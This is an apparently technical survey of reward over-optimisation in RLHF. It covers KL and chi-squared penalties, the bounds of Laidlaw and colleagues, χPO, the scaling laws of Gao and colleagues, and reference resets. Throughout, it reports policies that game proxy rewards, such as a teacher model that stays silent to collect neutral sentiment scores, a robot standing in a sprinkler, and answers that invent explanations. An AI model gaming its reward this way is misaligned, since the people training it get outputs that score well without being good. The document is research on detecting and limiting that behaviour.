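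### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B as the pretrained reference model. The policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies between 0 and 1, and the conversation ended after 256 tokens. They could not find a fixed KL penalty that worked. A weak penalty did not restrain the policy once it discovered a high-reward strategy, and the policy learned nothing under a strong one. They instead built a network that could not exceed a given KL budget per conversation.

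With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to leave its turns empty. The student usually replied with an empty turn too, and the classifier gave each of these replies a neutral score of 0.5. Because empty turns are short, the conversation had room for many of them. The policy used most of its budget on the first few, after which Mixtral itself predicted more empty turns. With 10 nats, the policy followed the same strategy less consistently.

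GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts from the different models and preferred the less optimised one each time.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model and 10-nat policy | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| Reference model and 20-nat policy | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| 10-nat policy and 20-nat policy | 82.3% | 17.7% |

Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but the share of empty turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and increased with 20.

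Cohen and colleagues argue that Mixtral makes this behaviour too likely. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to raise an event's probability from 1 in 22,000 to certainty, and they doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the policy is further from real conversations than from Mixtral. This inference requires a policy that is silent almost every time. If the policy were silent half the time, silence in real conversations would have to be rarer than about 1 in 2 billion to establish a divergence above 10 nats.

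The experiment shows that a policy can incur KL divergence when it starts a simple pattern and then add little more by continuing it. It does not test what happens after an unprecedented event. It also does not confirm that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, since silence was rewarded only because of the particular reward function used.

### Deferring to people

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible hypothesis about the trusted people. Suppose one hypothesis gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The cautious model gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.1, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

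If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the cautious model never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do. Any policy within $b$ nats of this model is then also within $b$ nats of those people. The need for help declines over time. However, the exact model cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation they would trust where mistakes could be catastrophic.

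In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot, because a good result such as a cure for malaria may require steps that no person would take. Another replied that a system able to extend its idea of reward to new situations may be equally able to extend its idea of normal behaviour. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit a superhuman system.

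Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the requirement to imitate. Their agent maximises reward but believes that a very bad reward, $-L$, is possible, although actual rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it has, by its own estimate, little to gain from a novel situation and much to lose. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. They prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that, if $L$ is large enough, it never causes a simple kind of event before a mentor has done so.

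Each additional bit in an event's description doubles the $L$ that the guarantee requires, so an event with a 100-bit description needs an $L$ of about $10^{30}$ times an unknown constant. The proven limit on how often the agent hands over control for safety is proportional to $L$, so it is useless at that size. The agent also avoids harmless novelty, cannot be computed exactly, and has not yet been tested experimentally.

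A more practical approach changes the reward model to give low scores where its estimates are uncertain. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained with PPO on an ordinary proxy reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. With the pessimistic reward, the penalty made results worse because it also excluded good policies far from the reference model.

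## Lower bounds on true reward from the chi-squared divergence

Most bounds based on KL divergence don't account for how well the proxy reward tracks the true one. Developers can usually get some idea of this by checking whether people agree with the proxy on ordinary outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a lower bound on the true reward from that agreement. The bound uses the chi-squared divergence, which grows quickly when a rare output becomes common.

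### Correlated proxies

In their definition, a *correlated proxy* is a reward function that has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward on the reference model's behaviour. The two rewards may disagree by any amount on outputs that the reference model never produces. The negative of the true reward is not a correlated proxy, so a policy that does badly by maximising it does not count as reward hacking.

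Laidlaw and colleagues then define reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference model, in which case the developer would have done better to skip the training. The usual meaning is broader. In the earlier example with three answers to a programming question, the optimal policy for $\beta=1$ invents an explanation 27% of the time, but it is not hacking in this sense because its mean true reward of 0.39 is still above the reference model's 0.29. The policy for $\beta=0.5$ is hacking, since its mean true reward is only 0.07.

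A learned reward correlates with the true reward if it is accurate enough on average. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's outputs is a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, the correlation $\rho$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. Their argument gives the stronger bound $\sqrt{1-\epsilon}$, so an error of 36% of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8.

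### Deriving the bound

Let $z$ be the proxy reward in standard units, meaning that we subtract its mean under the reference model and divide by its standard deviation $s$ there. Let $z^*$ be the true reward in its own standard units. We can split the proxy into a part along the true reward and a residual:

$$z=\rho\,z^*+e.$$

Under the reference model, the residual $e$ has mean zero and variance $1-\rho^2$. Under the policy, its mean can be different. With $w=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

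$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[(w-1)\,e]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[(w-1)^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}=\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

The policy's mean proxy reward is $\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[z^*]$ plus this quantity, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[z^*]\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[z]-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right).$$

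The left-hand side is the gain in true reward, measured in standard deviations. For $\rho=0.8$, the bound guarantees an improvement whenever the proxy gain exceeds $0.6\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose to maximise the mean proxy reward minus $s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The right-hand side of the bound is zero for the reference model, so a policy that maximises it exactly cannot have a lower true reward than the reference model. This rules out hacking as they define it, if the developer knows $\rho$.

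The largest gain that the bound can certify is $(1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2})/\rho$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This multiple falls from 0.5 at a correlation of 0.8 to 0.1 at a correlation of 0.2, even though the factor $1/\rho$ grows as the correlation weakens.

The bound also cannot always certify a gain. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. In these cases, the proxy reward varies between situations that the policy cannot choose, just as a chat model cannot choose its prompts. For a single prompt with finitely many outputs, a certified gain is always possible. Setting $w=1+cz$ for a small $c$ makes both the proxy gain and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ equal to $c$, so the right-hand side is positive. Measuring the correlation separately for each prompt would avoid the problem but would require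 many more judgements of the true reward.

### Why KL divergence needs a further assumption

The chi-squared divergence appears because Cauchy–Schwarz multiplies the average of $(w-1)^2$, which is that divergence, by the residual's variance, which the correlation determines. The inequality for KL divergence instead uses the average of $\exp(\lambda e)$ under the reference model, where $e$ is the residual, and the correlation does not bound that average.

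Suppose $\rho=0.8$ and the residual is almost zero except on outputs that the reference model produces once in 100 million tries. A variance of 0.36 then allows a residual of 6,000 on those outputs. A policy that produces them once in a thousand tries has a mean residual of 6, so the proxy can rise by 6 standard deviations with no gain in true reward. As in the earlier power-law example, the KL divergence is only 0.0105 nats. The chi-squared divergence is about 100, so the bound allows a mean residual of up to $0.6\times\sqrt{100}=6$, which this policy reaches.

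Even rarer outputs can produce the same rise at an even smaller KL divergence, so no bound that uses only the correlation and the KL divergence can cover such cases. If the residual is also sub-Gaussian with scale $\tau$, a KL version of the bound holds, with $\tau\sqrt{2K}$ replacing the square root, where $K$ is the KL divergence.

### A test with best-of-64 sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling makes a convenient test because we can calculate every term. Suppose the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal under the reference model, with a correlation of 0.8. The largest of 64 standard normal draws averages 2.34, so best-of-64 raises the proxy reward by 2.34 standard deviations. Mroueh shows that the chi-squared divergence is at most $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, and the formula is exact when there are no ties. For $n=64$ it gives $63^2/127=31.25$. The guarantee is therefore

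$$\frac{2.34-0.6\times\sqrt{31.25}}{0.8}=\frac{2.34-3.35}{0.8}=-1.26.$$

The bound allows the true reward to fall by 1.26 standard deviations. It actually rises by $0.8\times2.34=1.88$.

| Samples | Proxy gain | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | +0.44 | +0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | +0.19 | +1.41 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 31.25 | −1.26 | +1.88 |

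The guarantee is positive up to 21 samples. To certify any improvement from best-of-64, the correlation would have to be above 0.91.

The gap comes from the residual. Its mean under best-of-64 is 0.84, but Cauchy–Schwarz allows a mean as high as 3.35, which it would reach if the residual were proportional to the change in probability. A more careful argument uses the fact that part of this change must account for the proxy gain, but it raises the lower bound only from −1.26 to −1.17.

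The bound cannot be improved using only the correlation and the two other numbers in the test, because some true reward has a correlation of exactly 0.8 with the proxy and still falls by 1.17. This reward rises with the proxy at first and then drops, which is the typical pattern of over-optimisation. It is 1.2 standard deviations above its mean where the proxy is 1 above, 0.5 above where the proxy is 2 above, and 3.6 below where the proxy is 3 above.

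Knowing that the errors have normal tails would improve the guarantee more than a better inequality would. The residual would then be sub-Gaussian with scale 0.6. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, so the KL version of the bound would guarantee a gain of 1.04. The chi-squared bound is weaker here because it also holds for errors with much heavier tails.

The bound also depends heavily on how a policy reaches its proxy reward. The optimal policy under a KL penalty can reach the same proxy gain of 2.34 with a smaller KL divergence of 2.75 nats. But its chi-squared divergence is 242, because the exponential weights make the highest-scoring outputs far more common. The guaranteed change in true reward falls to −8.7, although true reward still rises by 1.88.

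At the distances of the training runs described earlier, the bound is almost uninformative. The chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^K-1$, so it is at least 402 at 6 nats and about 22,000 at 10 nats. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy would have to rise by more than 12 standard deviations at 6 nats and 89 at 10 nats for the bound to guarantee an improvement.

### The three-answer example

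The bound is much tighter in the programming example, where the optimiser does exploit a flaw. The proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.73 under the reference model. The table gives the bound in ordinary units of reward.

| Policy | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed change in mean true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum, β = 2 | 0.30 | +0.075 | +0.092 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 6.9 | +0.094 | +0.098 |
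| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 82 | −0.231 | −0.224 |

The bound certifies the first two policies and correctly does not certify the third. With only three answers, there are few ways to reweight the reference model, so the worst case is close to the actual case.

These figures assume that the developer knows the correlation. It is 0.73 instead of 1 only because of a hack that appears once in a hundred outputs. A developer who checked 100 outputs could easily see no hack and would then estimate the correlation as 1. The bound would then imply that the true reward rises by 3.4 at $\beta=0.5$, as much as the proxy.

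### Occupancy measures

Laidlaw and colleagues state their theorem for agents that act over many steps and collect rewards along the way. A policy's *occupancy measure* is the share of time that it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting less:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The expected return, suitably scaled, is the average reward under $\mu_\pi$, so the derivation above still holds if $w$ is the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures.

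The usual penalty compares action probabilities in each state, so it can miss a large change in which states the policy reaches. In a simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

For a wide class of divergences, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average action-level divergence can guarantee an improvement, whatever the penalty's scale. In their construction, the reference policy has a small probability at each step of leaving a good state for a bad one, and it can never return. The proxy ranks these two states in the wrong order but agrees with the true reward elsewhere. With $\gamma=0.99$, the reference policy leaves with probability 1%. Raising this to 2% adds only 0.004 nats of divergence per step in the good state, but it reduces the good state's share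 of the time spent in the two states from a half to a third, which raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

The theorem concerns the average divergence per step. The discounted total of the action-level KL divergences is at least as large as the KL divergence between occupancy measures, so penalising the total gives some protection against slow drift. However, the bound requires the chi-squared divergence, not the KL divergence.

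For a chat model that writes one response, action and occupancy divergences are the same if the complete response counts as a single action. The prompt is then the only state, and the policy cannot change the prompts, so the ratio of occupancies equals the ratio of response probabilities. If each token counts as an action, the KL divergences still match, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text. The chi-squared divergences differ because they compound across tokens instead of adding up. Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy limits to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

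### Five environments

They tested the theory in four simulated environments and one language-model task, each with a proxy that unrestrained training exploits:

- In the traffic simulation, some cars merging onto a motorway are under the policy's control. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short journeys. Without restraint, a car stops on the slip road and blocks everyone behind it, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely.
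- In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- The glucose simulation uses a proxy that gives priority to the price of insulin over the patient's health.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, from which every tomato looks watered.
- The language model has 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

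Occupancy measures are hard to calculate, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output approximates the logarithm of the occupancy ratio. The method needed safeguards against extreme values, and training crashed when they removed the limit on the network's contribution to the reward.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands. The occupancy rows use states and actions together.

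| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no restraint | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
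| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward, no restraint | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The benefit of penalizing occupancy divergence is clearest in glucose control, where action-level penalties left the policy no better than the reference, while both occupancy penalties recovered most of the possible improvement. Chi-squared gained only 1.3 over KL there, so the choice of divergence mattered little, but in the tomato environment most of the improvement came from using chi-squared instead of KL.

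For the versions in the table, occupancy penalties consistently do better than action-level ones, as Laidlaw and colleagues conclude. But they also tested penalties on states alone, and the conclusion does not always hold for those. Among the chi-squared penalties, the state-only version gave the best result for the pandemic, −10.68, and the worst for traffic, −2.18, barely better than the reference policy.

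In the language-model test, the medians of 16.94 and 16.81 are close, and the main difference is reliability. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the reference model's, the win rates ranged from 52% to 54% over the five chi-squared runs. They ranged from 12% to 54% with KL because one run ended in reward hacking.

The researchers chose each penalty coefficient by the true reward it produced, which developers cannot normally do, so the range of coefficients that work is more informative than the best score. Models trained with the chi-squared penalty beat the reference model at five of the nine coefficients tested, from 0.0008 to 0.08. Those trained with the KL penalty did so at only two, 0.025 and 0.08.

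The KL penalty in this test was the K3 estimator added to the loss. As described earlier, this penalises the reversed KL divergence. The chi-squared penalty was $w+1/w-2$, whose gradient on the policy's own samples is that of the reversed KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence. The experiment therefore supports adding a chi-squared term, but it does not compare chi-squared with the usual KL penalty.

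### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the same divergence to training from a fixed set of human comparisons. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy satisfies $r=\beta\log w$ plus a constant for each prompt. DPO substitutes $\beta\log w$ for the reward in the formula that predicts which response people prefer, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons.

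Huang and colleagues instead penalise half the chi-squared divergence plus the KL divergence. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,(w+\log w)+\text{constant},$$

so their method, χPO, replaces $\log w$ in DPO with $w+\log w$. They also clip extreme differences between the two responses. They keep the KL term because a chi-squared penalty alone can give some outputs a probability of exactly zero, where the formula fails.

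The extra $w$ has a large effect on rare outputs. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the combined penalty caps $w$ at $1+R/\beta$, while the KL penalty alone allows up to $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the caps are 21 and 485 million. In the three-answer example the optimal policies are:

| Penalty | β | Vague reply | Partial fix | Invented explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.3 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
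| KL | 0.5 | 2% | 7% | 91% |
| Combined | 0.5 | 45% | 49% | 6% |
| Combined | 0.15 | 3% | 76% | 21% |

Mean true reward is the share of partial fixes. Across all values of $\beta$, it peaks at about 0.41 with the KL penalty and 0.76 with the combined penalty. The peak is higher with the combined penalty because a common good answer can replace a common bad one before the rare hack dominates.

The same cap also limits how much training can raise the probability of good answers that start out rare. If a correct solution starts at a probability of one in a million, training with a coefficient of 0.05 cannot raise it above 21 in a million. A chi-squared penalty is therefore a poor choice for tasks with a reliable automatic check and a low initial success rate.

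### The guarantee and its coverage condition

The guarantee of Huang and colleagues compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\bar\pi$. With $n$ comparisons and a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall in true reward is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\bar\pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C(\bar\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi}\left[\frac{\bar\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=1+\chi^2(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

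$V$ limits the reward differences that the policies can express, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The *coverage coefficient* $C$ measures how well the reference model's samples represent $\bar\pi$. A policy that always gives an answer with reference probability ½ has a coefficient of 2. If the answer's reference probability is one in a thousand, the coefficient is 1,000 and the same guarantee requires 500 times as many comparisons.

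For DPO, the known guarantees depend on the worst coverage of any policy in the class, including poor ones. χPO avoids this dependence through its penalty. If the reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference model is $\varepsilon$, its error under a policy is roughly at most $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, again by Cauchy–Schwarz. The penalty is proportional to $\beta C$, and $\varepsilon\sqrt C-\beta C$ is at most $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$, which bounds the expected error beyond the penalty however far the trained policy moves.

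Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a response that the reference model gives half the time and two others that it gives with probability $1/(2n)$ each. One of the rare responses is better than the common one and the other is worse. With a probability of about 14%, neither rare response appears in any of the $n$ comparisons, and the fitted reward may score the bad one as if it were the good one. If it does, then for $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$ the optimal policy gives the bad response 96% of the time under a KL penalty, compared with 0.5% under the combined penalty. A larger $\beta$ avoids much of the problem in this example, since at 0.15 the KL optimum gives the common response 94% of the time. They also construct a more elaborate example in which no $\beta$ works well for DPO.

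The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The comparisons must come from the reference model's own outputs, and a single reward must explain people's choices. If preferences can be circular, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a guarantee of this kind.
- The network must be able to represent the optimal policy.
- The best $\beta$ depends on the coverage of the policy one hopes to match, and the researchers do not know how to choose it from data. A default choice makes the shortfall proportional to $C$ instead of $\sqrt C$.

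The bound is numerically vacuous for language models. If $\Pi$ contains every setting of a billion 16-bit parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 11 billion, while Stiennon and colleagues had about 65,000 comparisons. The theorem indicates which policies are easier to match with limited data, but not how close a particular run will come.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used GPT-4o to compare the results with a baseline, and the table shows win rates averaged over three runs.

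| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO does better when training is too long or the penalty is too weak, though it too declined after four passes at the larger $\beta$. The comparison somewhat favours χPO because the same $\beta$ restrains it more strongly. It stayed much closer to the reference model in KL divergence, and the researchers did not try DPO with a larger coefficient. Laidlaw and colleagues got similar results in a language-model test that used a similar combined penalty and sampled new outputs during training. The improvement was small at the best setting, but a much wider range of settings worked.

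## Experiments on over-optimisation and the strength of the penalty

Beyond a few nats of KL divergence, the bounds permit almost any true reward, so only experiments can show how the true reward behaves there. These experiments must score many policies at many distances from the reference model. Having people judge them all would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. Most later work on over-optimisation copies their design or tests their conclusions.

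### A reward model in place of people

The researchers took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy using either best-of-$n$ sampling or PPO. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

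One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by a small proxy's score was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes. Its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the correct answer's, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model and, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, leave out any gap between the gold model and what people want.

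### The two curves

Let $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Averaged over many prompts, the gain in gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_g d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_g\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta_g$ are fitted separately for each method, and $\beta_g$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient $\beta$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks.

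| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta_g)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta_g-1}$ |
| Gain in gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta_g)$ | $\beta_g\,e^{\alpha/\beta_g-1}$ |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, or a KL divergence of about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data already collected.

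The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right when $d$ is very small. As $d$ approaches zero, $\alpha-\beta_g\log d$ grows without limit, so the predicted gain eventually exceeds the square-root bound, whatever the spread of the gold reward. Gao and colleagues also say that the formula probably fails at small distances, but the alternatives they tried predicted the gain less well at large distances.

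With larger proxy reward models, the gold reward peaked higher and at a greater divergence. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the divergence at which the gold reward peaked, although the larger policy started from a better score and gained less. In these experiments, how far a policy could safely move therefore depended mainly on the reward model. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance, whatever its size.

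Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain. The divergence of best-of-$n$ grows with $\log n$, while the divergence of an unpenalised PPO run grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows a different amount of optimisation for each method. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

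The same curve appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A correction that discouraged long answers changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

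### The penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several KL penalties, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the penalised and unpenalised runs had about the same gold reward. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, so it affected the gold reward much as stopping training early would.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence. This agrees with the theory, since the optimal policy under a penalty has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence. The derivation does not guarantee that the additional proxy reward is also true reward, and in this experiment it was not. PPO's own limit on each update also slows drift from the initial policy, and it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues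 could not explain the difference, and they warn that their result on the penalty may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

A more recent experiment suggests that the penalty is not always equivalent to early stopping. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results. The researchers stopped every run early according to its win rate on the training prompts, so the penalty should have added little if its only effect was to stop training early.

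| Model size | Before reward training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The penalised models won more often against the reference answers at every size. The two studies' results do not directly contradict each other, because the studies used different algorithms and only Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal divergence. But a developer who replaced the penalty with early stopping on the AlpacaFarm task would have lowered the win rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points.

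### Comparison data and the useful KL budget

How far a policy can usefully move should also depend on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this dependence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a simple model of the problem to propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

Suppose there is a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses and a budget of $K$ nats. The gain in mean true reward is then at most

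$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit is the square-root bound. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ normal draws. Aouad and colleagues construct a data set and a policy that come within a constant factor of this limit.

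With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.001$, the second limit corresponds to 6.4 nats, and a larger KL budget could not raise the ceiling on the gain. Ten times as many comparisons would extend the useful budget to 8.7 nats but raise the ceiling by only about a sixth.

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which was not significantly worse. For the larger proxies, the difference between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ was significant when the labels were free of noise.

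The experiment supports slow, roughly logarithmic growth more than the theory behind it. All the test prompts and responses were new. In the theoretical model, a policy learns nothing about responses missing from the comparisons, so the predicted gain would be zero. The actual gains came from the reward models' ability to generalise, which the theory represents only through the crude parameter $p$. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies, instead using best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of the same 8,192 samples, which cannot diverge by more than 9 nats from a uniform choice among them.

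The theory does not predict over-optimisation either. Its proxy is the average true reward of each response given the comparison data, so the expected proxy and true rewards are equal under every policy that uses those data. Extra KL divergence then neither raises nor lowers the expected true reward. Gold reward can fall, as Gao and colleagues measured, only if the proxy overrates the responses that optimisation selects. Two of the remedies below try to correct this directly.

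### Resetting the reference model

One remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and every round follows the same curve from its own starting point, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta_g\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_g\log d+\beta_g\log k).$$

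Four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain of a single round, measured at the distance where the single round's gain peaks. This assumes that distances add up in $d$ and that the constants stay fixed. The calculation must fail for large $k$, because the predicted gain would again exceed the square-root bound.

A *reference reset* is cheaper, since it leaves the reward model alone. After a fixed number of steps, the current policy becomes the new reference model, and the penalty starts again from zero. If training reaches the optimum in every stage, then after $k$ stages

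$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{k-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum of a single run with coefficient $\beta/k$. In the three-answer programming example, two stages at $\beta=1$ give the same policy as one run at $\beta=0.5$, which invents an explanation 91% of the time. According to this formula, resets have the same effect as weakening the penalty.

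Ackermann and colleagues tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They trained one 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with the reference reset every 200 steps at $\beta=0.3$, and another with a fixed reference at $\beta=0.06$. The prediction was that the two would match after five stages. After 1,200 steps their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. Resets also gave more gold reward at a given KL divergence than any fixed penalty they tried, so the improvement did not come just from stopping at a better KL divergence.

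Ackermann and colleagues measured the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries. The next table gives their results. TR-DPO is a version of DPO that updates the reference model during training.

| Model | Before reward training | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
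| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets improved three of the four models by 8 to 16 points and did nothing for the fourth, which already had the best score.

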